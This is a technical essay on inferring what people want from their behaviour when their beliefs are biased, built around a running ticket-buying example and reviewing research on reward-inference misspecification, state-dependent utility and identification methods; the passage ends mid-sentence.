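### What an assistant does with the wrong value

Suppose the observer builds an assistant that buys tickets for the buyer. The assistant uses the correct probability of 90% and the inferred value of 83, so it calculates that the ticket is worth 75 and refuses a price of 80. The ticket is actually worth 90 to the buyer on average, so refusing it costs the buyer 10 on average. The buyer would have refused too, because they underestimate the probability. The assistant's correct probability brings no benefit because the inferred value already has the buyer's mistake built into it.

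The problem gets worse when the assistant meets conditions unlike those in the data. If the observer had inferred a value of 250 from purchases made after bad news, the assistant would pay up to 225 after good news for a ticket that can never be worth more than 100.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two uses of inferred rewards. A reward used to imitate someone need not match what they really want, as long as it helps the imitation. In this example, an assistant that always buys after the same kind of news can still do as well as its owner, even if it has inferred the wrong value. The wrong value does harm when the aim is to find out what people want, so as to act on better information or in new situations.

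### How large the error can get

The ticket shows that a small error about what a person believes can produce a large error about what they want. Suppose the correct probability of winning is 1% and the buyer believes it is 2%. The buyer will pay 2 where a Bayesian would pay 1, which would be hard to notice. An observer who assumes the buyer believes 1% will infer that the buyer values the prize at 200, when the true value is 100.

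Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how general this problem is. They measured the gap between the policy that the observer assumes and the person's real one by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Their first result is for problems with continuous actions, such as choosing a steering angle. However small a gap one allows, and whatever actions the observer has recorded, there is a possible person within that gap for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half of the largest possible, even though the recorded actions are the ones this person was most likely to take.

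The proof changes the person's behaviour at the recorded actions and almost nowhere else. Such a person would, for example, favour an angle of 31.7 degrees but avoid 31.6. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, which seems right.

Their second result rules such people out with an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. The log probability of each action must also curve downwards, by at least some amount c, as the reward parameters change. Then

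expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average policy gap

where the average is over the situations that the person actually gets into. The error therefore shrinks as the observer's model improves, but how small it is depends on c. For the ticket, the curvature is proportional to p². Other things equal, it is 8,100 times smaller for a ticket with a 1% chance than for one with a 90% chance, so the same gap in behaviour allows an error in value 90 times as large. Choices about improbable outcomes carry little information about how much people value them, and a small belief error can swamp it.

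Hong and colleagues also derived a bound for belief errors, meaning wrong probabilities for where each action leads. The policy gap is at most the size of the belief error multiplied by 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − d)², where d is the discount factor. With five actions, rewards of up to 1 and d = 0.99, the multiplier is 100,000. The bound shrinks in proportion to the belief error, but it is very loose for people who look far ahead.

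The errors in their simulations were much milder. In one test, a simulated person walks through a grid towards a goal of unknown value, past lava and a nearer stopping point worth 1. Each move has a 30% chance of going the wrong way, and the person underestimates that chance. The person therefore heads for the distant goal when the safe stop would be wiser, and an observer who assumes the person's beliefs are correct must infer a stronger liking for the goal. In another test, a simulated pilot lands a spacecraft but misjudges the engines' thrust. In both tests, a small gap in behaviour went with a small error in the inferred reward.

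They then collected landings from ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. These people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the assumed model from near-perfect play towards this imitation policy, the reward error fell steadily. This is encouraging, but the researchers had set up the series of models to end at the true one. The result shows that partial progress towards the right model reduces the error, but not how anyone would find that model.

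### When nearly right is not good enough

Skalse and Abate start from a definition. A model of behaviour is a function that turns a reward into a policy. The observer assumes the function f, while the person really follows g. The observer sees the behaviour g(R\*) that comes from the true reward R\*, and settles on some reward R for which f(R) is the same behaviour. The model f is robust to misspecification with g if every R that the observer could settle on in this way is equivalent to R\*. (The definition also requires that f find an equivalent reward when it is correct, and that g never produce behaviour that f rules out.)

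"Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards rank all possible policies in the same order. By this strict standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong β and no other error. A looser standard requires only that the two rewards have the same best policies. The Boltzmann model then tolerates anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best one most often. The conservative buyer meets this condition at most prices. But the belief error breaks even the looser guarantee at prices between 75 and 90 after two good signals, when the buyer usually refuses a ticket they ought to buy, and at prices between 10 and 25 after two bad signals, when the buyer usually buys one they ought to refuse.

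Neither standard allows for wrong transition probabilities (the probabilities of where each action leads). In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that nearly right transition probabilities can fail to yield a nearly right reward, contrary to what they had supposed in 2022. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies identically. If the assumed transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, the observer cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, which they call very large. The same is true of the discount factor, but a wrong β still does no harm.

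If the observer's method allows rewards of any size on any outcome, no belief error is small enough to be safe in every case. For example, a gamble that wins 1,000 with a probability of 90% and otherwise loses 9,000 is worth nothing on average. If the probability is 90.1%, it is worth 10. If the stakes are a thousand times as large, the same tenth of a percentage point is worth 10,000.

The ticket example avoids this problem because it assumes a losing ticket is worth nothing, which leaves only one unknown. The error in value is then proportional to the error in belief for any given probability. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may remove the bad cases, but the true reward must be among those that remain.

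They also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error as the plain distance between two sets of numbers. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the ranking of policies unchanged but counts as a large error, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs count as close. They add that nobody has shown how often strong log-concavity holds.

These criticisms are fair, but the two sets of results are compatible. Hong and colleagues bound the average error under an extra assumption, and each of their tests had one unknown, such as the value of the goal. Skalse and Abate ask what an observer can guarantee for every reward under consideration. Someone estimating the value of a single prize has more reason for optimism than someone estimating the value of every outcome in a long chain of decisions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites both groups as evidence that reward inference can be highly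 brittle, but Hong and colleagues also found the bound on average error.

A later paper, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026), studies an observer who must estimate a hidden situation with an imperfect model of how it changes. The belief error is therefore the observer's, not the person's. The paper's bound on the reward error includes one term that vanishes as people make more comparisons and another that depends on the accuracy of the observer's model. More comparisons don't reduce the second term, just as more ticket prices leave the estimate at 85.4.

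### When fitting β helps anyway

Adjusting β cannot move the point of indifference, but it often improves the results. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues simulated people crossing a grid of coloured tiles, and an observer had to work out how much each colour was worth. The researchers first estimated β from behaviour under known rewards, then used it to infer an unknown reward. They measured regret, which is 0 if the inferred reward leads to behaviour as good as the true reward would, and 1 if the behaviour is no better than random.

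One simulated person cared too little about the future and too much about the most intense moments. With β at its usual default of 1, average regret was 0.37. Fitting β cut it to 0.11, and using a perfect model of the biases cut it to 0.05. The standard errors are about 0.1, so the last two averages are hard to tell apart.

The only belief bias in the study was optimism or pessimism, in which people think an outcome is more likely, or less likely, the better it is for them. Fitting β brought no improvement for this bias, and regret rose as the bias got stronger. The best-fitting β varied from one reward to another, so a value estimated under known rewards did not carry over well to others. At some strong settings of the bias, no reward made the Boltzmann model behave like the simulated person.

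The study also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. We can see why from the ticket example. Suppose the conservative buyer refuses a price of 80 after good news. If the observer sets β at 1, this one refusal favours a value of 83 over the true value of 100 by about 22,000 to 1. With β at 0.1, the ratio is only 2.3 to 1. The observer is then slower to rule out the true value, which helps when data are scarce, as in these simulations, where observers inferred each reward from only five pieces of feedback. But the lower β only delays the wrong conclusion, since after ten such refusals the odds against the true value are still over 4,000 to 1.

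Ghosal and colleagues also tried the method on seven people, using deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β improved the inferences from people's demonstrations and did not worsen those from their comparisons of finished routes, which most people judged well. The researchers point out that comparing finished routes does not involve beliefs about where actions lead. The method requires asking people to act on a reward the researcher made up, and they may not pursue it the way they pursue their own goals.

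### When a bias makes choices more informative

An observer who knows the bias may learn more from a biased person's choice than from a perfect Bayesian's. Suppose a ticket costs 70 after two good signals, and its payout is worth either 80 or 100 to the buyer. A Bayesian values the ticket at 72 or 90 and buys it either way, so the observer can't tell from the purchase which payout value is right. The conservative buyer values it at 60 or 75, and so buys only if the payout is worth 100. At a price of 85, the conservative buyer refuses either way, and only the Bayesian's choice is informative.

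Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found this effect in simulations. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small random decision problems, each with 64 possible rewards. For every kind except loss aversion, some strength of the bias led to better inferences than perfect rationality did, provided the observer knew the bias exactly. With the longest records of behaviour, moderate optimism did best. In one of their grids, a rational person always detours around a hole, whichever of two rewards is larger, while an optimist risks the hole to head for the larger reward.

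When the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann choices, the inferences were sometimes worse than if the observer had ignored the behaviour and kept the initial guess. A roughly correct model often gave better inferences than the Boltzmann assumption, even when it had the strength of the bias wrong. The same is true in the ticket example. An observer who knows that the buyer is conservative but sets γ at 0.7 instead of 0.5 infers 91 after good news and 141 after bad, compared with 83 and 250 if the observer assumes Bayes' rule. But a γ taken from evidence of a different strength can still move the estimate the wrong way, as the card experiment showed.

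All these people were simulated. Chan, Critch and Dragan explain that nobody can check an inference about a real person's reward without already knowing that reward, and that people's answers may be biased too if they are asked about it.

Only some of the biases in the three sets of experiments concern beliefs:

| Study | Biases in beliefs | Other biases or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Thinking slips are rarer than they are; misjudging engine thrust | Short-sightedness; a pilot with too little training |
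| Ghosal and colleagues | Optimism and pessimism | Short-sightedness; attending only to intense moments |
| Chan, Critch and Dragan | Optimism and pessimism; illusion of control | Choice noise; loss aversion; attending only to intense moments; three forms of discounting or short-sightedness |

All the biases in the middle column distort the simulated people's probabilities for what an action will lead to, whereas the ticket buyer receives evidence and weighs it badly. The bias closest to the ticket buyer's is the illusion of control, which Chan, Critch and Dragan model by raising each probability to a power n and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With n above 1, people are too sure of what will happen. With n at 0.5, a probability of 90% becomes 75%, which is the ticket buyer's belief.

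The match depends on the even prior. In the two-weight rule, a power of n sets both the prior weight δ and the evidence weight γ to n, but the ticket buyer gives the prior its full weight. The second-best setting in the random problems was n = 0.1, which flattens probabilities far more than the ticket buyer does. This result is a hint that conservatism could be informative to an observer who knew its exact form, though none of these studies tested that directly.

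Recent work on people who are still learning does not fill this gap. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves that an observer can recover the reward of someone who makes Boltzmann choices while learning what each option is worth. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates approach the truth fast enough for the average error to vanish over time. A ticket buyer with a γ of 0.5 would approach the truth about a single ticket after enough signals, but would repeat the same mistake after the first two signals about the next ticket.

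## Can behaviour alone separate what people want from what they believe?

Suppose an observer meets the ticket buyer only after two signals in favour of G, when the buyer will pay up to 75. The observer knows the signals, but not the evidence weight γ or the value V of the payout. The two signals multiply the odds by 9 under Bayes' rule and by 9^γ for this buyer, so

V × 9^γ / (1 + 9^γ) = 75

This price fits a Bayesian (γ = 1) who values the payout at 83, the conservative buyer (γ = 0.5), who values it at 100, and someone who ignores the signals (γ = 0) and values it at 150. Every value above 75 fits some γ, although values above 150 need a negative one, which means the buyer treats evidence for the payout as evidence against it.

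After two bad signals, the buyer pays up to 25. If V and γ are the same in both conditions and the buyer starts from even odds, only a value of 100 and a γ of 0.5 fit. But if V can change with the news, the same prices also fit a Bayesian who loves an upset, to whom winning is worth 83 after two good signals, 100 with no news and 250 after two bad signals. The two buyers would pay the same in every condition, so more tickets of the same kind can't distinguish them. Most observers would find the conservative buyer more plausible. They may well be right, but they would be relying on what they already think about people, because the prices fit both accounts equally well.

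### One set of bets, many beliefs

Decision theorists know a general version of this problem. Let p(s) be the probability a person gives to state s of the world, and u(f(s)) the utility of what option f brings in that state. For any other set of positive probabilities q(s),

Σ p(s) × u(f(s)) = Σ q(s) × [p(s) / q(s)] × u(f(s))

The right-hand side describes someone with beliefs q whose utility depends on the state, because the factor p(s)/q(s) scales it up in some states and down in others. This person ranks all options as the first person does. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) gives the example of someone who is equally willing to bet on an event or against it. They may think the event has a probability of 1/2 and value prizes equally either way. Or they may think it has a probability of 1/3 and value every prize at 1.5 times the usual amount if it happens and 0.75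 times if it doesn't.

Utility can depend on the state for ordinary reasons. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, describes a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological illness. She gives him a 10% chance of recovering within a year, and money would be worth more to her if he recovered because they could spend it together. If it would be worth three times as much, she will pay up to 25 for a bet that returns 100 if he recovers, since a 10% chance of gaining 75, tripled in value, balances a 90% chance of losing 25. An observer who assumes that money is worth the same to her in both cases will conclude that she gives him a 25% chance of recovering.

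Watching her respond to news does not help tell the two accounts apart. If she updates by Bayes' rule, each test result multiplies her odds by the same likelihood ratio under both, so they always predict the same bets. In log odds, the extra value of money adds a constant, just as a wrong prior would. The evidence weight γ is easier to identify because it changes how steeply her bets respond to news. A taste can produce the same bets as a wrong γ only if it changes with the evidence, as the upset-lover's does.

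In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage set out conditions under which a person's choices seem to fix a single set of probabilities. Two of them limit how the person's tastes can vary with the state of the world. First, someone who prefers one outcome to another must still prefer it when they would receive it only if a particular event happens, unless that event makes no difference to any of their choices. Second, the size of the prize must not affect which of two events the person would rather bet on.

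In *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015), a Mr Smith tests these conditions. His wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. If she lives, the utility of a sum of money x is simply x. Baccelli considers four ways in which her death might change that:

| If his wife died, Mr Smith would | Utility of x if she dies | His real belief that she will die | Belief that Savage's method gives |
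|---|---|---|---|
| Become more cautious | √x | 50% | None |
| Give up worldly things and prefer less money | −x | 33% | None |
| Stop caring about money | Constant | 50% | 0% |
| Enjoy everything half as much | x/2 | 50% | 33% |

The cautious husband breaks the condition about prizes. For a prize of 100, he would rather bet on an event that has a 10% chance of happening and in which his wife survives than on her death, but for a prize of 9 he would rather bet on her death. The husband who gives up worldly things breaks the other condition, so checking Savage's conditions would detect both men. The last two husbands satisfy every condition, but the method still gets their beliefs wrong.

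Savage's conditions thus exclude tastes whose direction or shape changes with the state, but allow tastes whose strength changes. The factor p(s)/q(s) changes only their strength. To get a single set of probabilities, one must also assume that utility is the same in every state, and Baccelli stresses that no choice could confirm this. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler drop the assumption but keep Savage's framework, and the probabilities are no longer unique.

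The economist Robert Aumann raised this difficulty with Savage, using a case like Mr Smith's, in a letter later published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). According to Tsakas, Savage replied that the problem was serious but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

Assuming that utility is independent of the state is good enough for predicting bets, but not for an assistant that has better information than the person. Tsakas reports that some early theorists saw no problem to solve, because they considered the assumption just a convenient way of writing things down that predicts the same choices. Suppose an assistant learns that the husband's chance of recovery is really 40%. If money is worth three times as much to the wife when he recovers, the bet is worth up to 67 to her. If money is worth the same either way, the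 bet is worth only 40. At a price of 50, she should take the bet in the first case and decline it in the second, but her own bets fit both cases.

Baccelli shows that there are exceptions outside ordinary expected utility, where choices can sometimes identify people's beliefs if the probabilities vary with the option. The probabilities may vary because people can influence what happens, or because they judge each option by the least favourable of several probabilities they consider possible. Identifying beliefs this way still requires assuming that the utility of an outcome in a given state doesn't also vary with the option. These exceptions don't help with the ticket buyer, who holds a single probability after each piece of news, even if it is badly calculated.

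### Too few numbers

In problems with many steps, the difficulty shows up in a simple count. Let |S| be the number of situations and |A| the number of actions available in each. An observer with unlimited data learns the probability of every action in every situation. Since these add up to 1 in each situation, that makes |S|(|A| − 1) separate numbers. Rawat and Rust count what lies behind the behaviour as

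1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|

for the discount factor, the rewards and the person's beliefs about where each action leads. With 10 situations and 3 actions, the observer has 20 numbers from which to work out 321. One could do the bookkeeping differently. The beliefs about each action must add up to 1, for instance, and the count of rewards treats one action in each situation as a fixed zero point. But no version comes anywhere near 20.

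Under the Boltzmann model, the 20 numbers give only differences between the values of actions:

log [P(a | s) / P(a′ | s)] = β × [Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)]

Each Q depends on the person's beliefs as well as on the reward. If the observer assumes beliefs p̃ when the person really holds beliefs p, the following reward makes up for the mistake:

assumed reward = r(s, a) + d × Σ [p(s′ | s, a) − p̃(s′ | s, a)] × V(s′)

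All the Q values, and therefore the behaviour, then stay the same whatever p̃ is. For example, a driver might think the motorway has a 10% chance of a traffic jam when the real chance is 30%. If a jam reduces the driver's reward by 20 and the discount factor is close to 1, an observer who assumes that the driver knows the real chance must add 4 to the driver's reward for taking the motorway. The observer's model then fits the behaviour perfectly but treats the driver's false belief as a liking for motorways.

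Even an observer who has the person's beliefs and discount factor exactly right cannot work out the reward from behaviour in one environment. Rawat and Rust show that any reward of the form

r(s, a) + d × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × h(s′) − h(s)

leads to the same behaviour as r, where h attaches an arbitrary number to each situation. The change works like a loan. The person receives d × h(s′) for setting out towards s′ and pays back h(s′) a step later, which is worth d × h(s′) at the time of setting out. No action gains or loses by it.

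Suppose a walker can take a left-hand path to the river or a right-hand path to the wood, and doesn't care which. The true reward is zero everywhere. With an h of 10 for the river and a discount factor of 0.9, an equally good account is that the walker gains 9 by taking the left-hand path and then loses 10 at the river. Both accounts predict a 50–50 choice as long as the left-hand path leads to the river. If a flood diverts that path to the wood, the walker in the second account still gains the 9 but avoids the loss. At β = 0.5, that account then predicts that the walker will take the left-hand path 99% of the time, although the real walker still doesn't care.

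The observer can still make some predictions despite this ambiguity. If someone offered the walker a known bonus for taking the left-hand path to the river, the observer would make the same forecast from every reward in the set, because the loans would still cancel. This holds only if the observer has the walker's beliefs right.

As an extreme case, Rawat and Rust also point out that an observer can always fit a person's behaviour by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. The fit always works because this reward describes someone who simply likes doing whatever they usually do.

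### Every reward fits some planner

If a person's choices follow a known rule, an observer can remove the ambiguity about loans by watching that person in sufficiently different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the case where nobody knows the rule. They assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, which is the most that behaviour could ever reveal.

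They divide the person into two parts. The reward R describes what the person wants. The planner is a function that takes any reward and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. An observer who knows the policy π has to find a planner and a reward such that

planner(R) = π

Their theorem is that for every policy π and every reward, some planner returns π when given that reward. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns π, whether the reward favours money, poverty or anything else.

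An assistant's regret is the amount by which its policy falls short of the best one for a given reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward that fits the person's behaviour gives it a regret of at least half the largest possible. Suppose it must choose between two options, each worth between −1 and 1 to the person. If it picks one, that option may be worth −1 and the other 1, for a regret of 2, the largest possible. If it tosses a coin, its average regret can still be 1.

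Several absurd pairs of planner and preferences fit the behaviour, including one whose planner ignores what the person wants. The ticket buyer might want nothing and name prices out of habit. The buyer might be perfectly rational and want only to name the price they actually name in each condition. Or the buyer might hate naming those prices and always do what they hate most. The behaviour also fits the correct account with both parts reversed, so that the buyer wants to lose money and systematically acts against that wish.

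The idea that someone wants the opposite of what they seem to want is less absurd if their beliefs are reversed too. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, whose hand could be beaten by only one unlikely pair of cards. Her opponent Bob has been playing as though he has exactly those cards. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and believe, based on the odds, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe, based on his confidence, that he will. Alice makes the same call in both cases, even though her values and her belief about who will win are reversed.

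A biased updating rule fits naturally into this scheme. It is one component of the planner, along with the prior, the model of the evidence and the choice noise. If the observer puts no limits on the rule, any value above 75 will explain all the ticket buyer's prices. The believed probability after each piece of news just has to be the price divided by the value:

| Signals | Highest price | Belief if the payout is worth 80 | Belief if it is worth 100 | Belief if it is worth 200 |
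|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two for G | 75 | 94% | 75% | 38% |
| One for G | 63.4 | 79% | 63% | 32% |
| None | 50 | 63% | 50% | 25% |
| One against G | 36.6 | 46% | 37% | 18% |
| Two against G | 25 | 31% | 25% | 13% |

The buyer in the last column is a pessimist who badly wants the prize, and the buyer in the first column is an optimist who wants it less. Both revise their beliefs in the right direction when they get news, and neither would seem absurd, unlike the buyer who acts out of habit.

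### Does the simplest explanation help?

Many theories often fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this won't work for inferring preferences from behaviour. They measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

In any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward gives the policy. This step takes very little code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The absurd pairs are always among the simplest, because building them from the policy takes only a few extra instructions. "Enjoys doing exactly this", for example, adds a line or two of code. The reversed account is about as simple as the correct one, since it only adds two minus signs.

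They prove this part on the assumption that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Without that assumption, a language could be designed to give any pair the shortest program. They also conjecture that the correct pair is much more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a correct account must include the size of every bias. In one experiment on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account has to include such details, whereas an account in which people want to do exactly what they do has no biases to describe. They add that people disagree about what counts as irrational, and that nobody has yet found a simple way to get from behaviour to a sensible account of it.

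The argument may prove too much, because a similar one applies to physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, but one could instead call the whole history of the universe its initial conditions and add a law that merely reads it out. This absurd pair is only slightly longer than the shortest description of the history. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide in physics, because the shortest description may well consist of the true laws and the true initial conditions. The absurd pair would then contain the true one plus some padding, so simplicity would favour the true one. Similarly, the shortest program for a person's behaviour may work by applying their real planner to their real reward. The proof doesn't rule this out, and neither does the intricacy of people's biases, since their behaviour is intricate too.

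One reply to the objection is that the correct pair specifies the size of the bias in every situation as well as the behaviour, so it must be longer than a description of the behaviour alone unless some short procedure can calculate the biases from the behaviour. Nobody has found such a procedure, which is some evidence for the conjecture but far from a proof. Simplicity might still pick out the right pair, but the objection gives no reason to count on this.

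The reversed account is harder to rule out by appealing to simplicity, because it isn't always clear which account is simpler. Defenders of simplicity can say that two superfluous minus signs make a theory slightly longer, and that physicists readily discard them. But engineers often describe a controller as minimising a loss, which is no more complicated than maximising a reward. A program that contains a list of numbers and an instruction to make them small is as short as one with the signs reversed. Physicists can choose either convention because every prediction stays the same, but an assistant that treats the list as the person's wishes will do the opposite of what the person wants if it picks the wrong one.

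An observer could require that people pursue their rewards at least roughly. This is a weak assumption, and it excludes the reversed account and some of the absurd ones. But it is already an assumption about the planner, and other bad accounts still satisfy it. Armstrong and Mindermann mention pairs that treat a person as acting from habit in some situations and as perfectly rational in the rest. The optimist and the pessimist in the table also satisfy it, since both pursue the prize sensibly, given what they believe.

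A measure of simplicity that counts running time as well as program length might penalise the explanation that a person wants to do exactly what they do, because the planner seems to have to check every possible action against the policy before choosing one. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the explanation in which the buyer acts from habit needs no extra time. They also sketch a proof that the other absurd pairs of planner and reward avoid the penalty if the planner can read the program that computes the reward.

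Examining the person's internal reasoning is more promising. One version of Alice calculates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's manner, so someone who could read the two programs could tell them apart. But this evidence goes beyond behaviour, and it helps only if the observer knows which parts of the program, or of a brain, represent the cards, Bob and winning.

### What behaviour can still establish

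The results show that no method can be sure to infer what a person wants from behaviour alone, however much of it is observed. They do not rule out predicting what the person will do, at least in conditions like those in the data, or drawing partial conclusions from modest assumptions. For example, if the ticket buyer wants the payout and follows expected value, paying 75 for the ticket shows that the payout is worth at least 75 to them, whatever they believe about their chance of winning, because no probability exceeds 1.

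Stronger assumptions narrow the possible answers. Suppose the observer assumes that the payout is worth the same whatever the news, and that the buyer follows the two-weight rule with an unknown γ and an unknown starting belief. Prices of 75 after good news and 25 after bad news also fit the pessimist who values the payout at 200, with a starting belief of 23% and a γ of 0.33. But that pessimist would pay only 45 without news, while the real buyer pays 50. All three prices together fit only a value of 100, with a γ of 0.5 and a starting belief of 50%.

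## What extra data or assumptions can separate them?

The easiest way to find out what a ticket's payout, such as a case of wine, is worth to the buyer is to offer to sell them the payout itself. The price they will pay for the wine doesn't depend on how likely they think the ticket is to win. If they will pay 100 for the wine and 75 for the ticket, they believe the ticket has a 75% chance of winning. But nobody can sell a guarantee of a husband's recovery or a successful career, and most records of behaviour contain no such offer. The observer then needs a variable that changes people's beliefs but not their preferences, or the reverse. Economists call the assumption that an observed variable does this an exclusion restriction.

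### Solving the ticket example

In the ticket example, the observer can assume that the signals change the buyer's belief about G but not the value of the payout. Suppose the observer also knows that the buyer starts at 50%. If the buyer treats good and bad news alike, two good signals raise the belief as much as two bad ones lower it, because the two pairs are equally strong. The two beliefs then add up to 100% whatever γ is, so the two prices add up to the value of the payout, 75 + 25 = 100. The belief after good news is therefore 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, and since 9^γ = 3, γ is 0.5.

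The observer can find the value this way without knowing the updating rule, as long as the buyer treats good and bad news alike. If γ were 0.7 for good news and 0.5 for bad, the prices would be 82 and 25, and the observer would infer a value of 107. That is much closer to the true value than the 250 an observer would infer from bad news alone by assuming Bayes' rule.

If the observer doesn't know the starting belief or the rule, several accounts fit both prices exactly, and only further conditions can separate them:

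| Account that fits prices of 75 and 25 | No news | One good signal | Four good signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value 100, start 50%, γ = 0.5 (the real buyer) | 50 | 63.4 | 90 |
| Value 90, start 58%, γ = 0.58, δ = 1 | 52.3 | 65.2 | 85 |
| Value 90, start 56%, γ = 0.58, δ = 1.47 | 50 | 65.2 | 85 |
| Value 100, start 50%, mixture rule with w = 0.375 | 50 | 65.6 | 80 |

A price with no news rules out the buyer who starts at 58%, but the gap in price is only 2.3. If the buyer's quotes varied by about 10 from one occasion to the next, the observer would need at least 75 of them before that gap was twice its standard error. The no-news price doesn't help at all if the buyer may also overweight the prior, as in the third row. The observer then needs a price after one signal or after four signals. Since the real buyer starts at even odds, measuring δ would require a ticket with a different starting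 probability.

Strong evidence is the best way to tell the mixture rule from the two-weight rule. After four good signals, the mixture rule gives a price of 80 and the two-weight rule gives 90. The signals have to arrive together, because a buyer who applies the mixture rule to one pair and then to the next would end up at 88. Even if they do, the mixture rule can also give 90 if w can vary with the evidence and is 0.18 for four signals.

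### Bets that reveal a mistake

Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, propose a general method that works the same way. They start with a setting where it is obvious what people want, usually more money, so that bets reveal beliefs. They compare those beliefs with the objective probabilities. If the two differ, they look for a theory of the mistake that also applies elsewhere, and use it to interpret choices where people's preferences are less obvious.

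Their main example is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of heads, tails is "due". In a shorter paper, *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), they imagine a woman betting on a fair coin that has just come up heads three times. She prefers a gamble that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails to one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. After three tails, she makes the opposite choice. With no previous flips, she takes whichever gamble has the larger total payoff. If money is worth the same to her however the coin lands, she must think a run makes the other side more likely. If she also cares only about the average payoff, she must put the chance of tails after three heads above about 54%.

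Now she chooses between gambles on fruit. After three heads, she prefers 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails to 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. An observer who assumes that she gives tails a 50% chance will be puzzled, because the gamble she turned down offers more of both fruits on average. The choice makes sense to an observer who knows that the gambler's fallacy leads her to think tails is more likely. She gives up a piece of fruit to get oranges rather than apples on tails, so she must like oranges better. If she gives tails a 60% chance and twice as much fruit is worth twice as much to her, an orange is worth at least 3.5 apples to her.

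One could also say that she has no false belief and just enjoys betting on a change. As with the buyer who loves an upset, her bets would be the same either way. Köszegi and Rabin call such tastes "wacky", and object that if this account were right, we could learn nothing from the fruit gambles about her preferences for oranges. They also point out that even economists who assume perfect rationality rely on assumptions that no choice can confirm. For example, someone who always picks cake over a painful death could, in principle, be happiest if the death were imposed without a choice.

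The argument is convincing for coins, because there is no obvious reason a dollar would be worth more on tails. It is weaker for fans who bet on their own team, or for the woman whose husband is ill. The method also works only if the mistake carries over from money to fruit. If only its direction carries over, the observer can conclude that she prefers oranges, but not by how much. Its size may not carry over, because the size of people's errors changes with the evidence and the question.

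Most events people care about, unlike a coin toss, have no known probability. For these, *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (Duraj, 2018) uses records of what actually happened. In one example, an employer hires more applicants from one group than another, although both groups succeed at the job half the time. The employer may believe that the favoured group succeeds more often, or may gain more from that group's successes. Suppose the employer loses 1 from each failure. An employer who gains 1 from a success and believes the chance of success is 60% expects to gain 0.2 from each hire. So does an employer who knows the chance is 50% but gains 1.4 from a success.

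These two employers make the same hiring decisions. But the employer with the false belief would pay up to 60 for a side bet that pays 100 if the new employee succeeds, while the employer with the taste would pay only up to 50. Duraj shows that an observer who sees choices from enough different sets of options, together with the outcomes, can recover both beliefs and tastes and test whether the beliefs are right. The method does not identify whether a false belief comes from a wrong prior, a misread signal or some other bias. It also assumes that prizes are worth the same in every state.

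### What choices reveal as a deadline approaches

Side bets are rare outside the laboratory. But An, Hu and Xiao (2021), in *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations*, show that researchers can sometimes infer both beliefs and preferences from ordinary choices, if people make the same kind of choice repeatedly.

As people approach a final period, such as retirement, the future affects their choices less and less. Suppose a household decides each year whether the wife will work, its income is either low or high, and staying at home has a reward of 0. In the final year there is no future to consider, so we can infer the reward for working from the household's choices, whatever it believes. If wives work 50% of the time in low-income households and 80% in high-income ones, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 gives rewards of log(0.5/0.5) = 0 and log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.

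Under this model, being able to choose in the final year is worth log(1 + exp(reward for working)), which is 0.69 to a low-income household and 1.61 to a high-income one. One year earlier, suppose that low-income wives work 55% of the time, a log odds of 0.20. Their reward for working is still 0, so this must come from what they expect work to do for next year's income. With a discount factor of 0.95,

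0.20 = 0.95 × (believed rise in the chance of high income) × (1.61 − 0.69)

The household therefore believes that working raises its chance of a high income by 23 percentage points. If the records show that the true increase is 40 points, the household is too pessimistic about work.

When the data stop before the final year, researchers can subtract each year's log odds from the next year's. The reward is the same every year, so it cancels, and the differences depend on people's beliefs and on how the value of the future changes. An and colleagues prove that, with J possible situations, these differences generally determine the beliefs if the data cover 2J years in a row, or J + 1 if the researchers already know everything people believe about the consequences of one action. Fewer years are enough if the data include the final year.

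The result depends on several assumptions:
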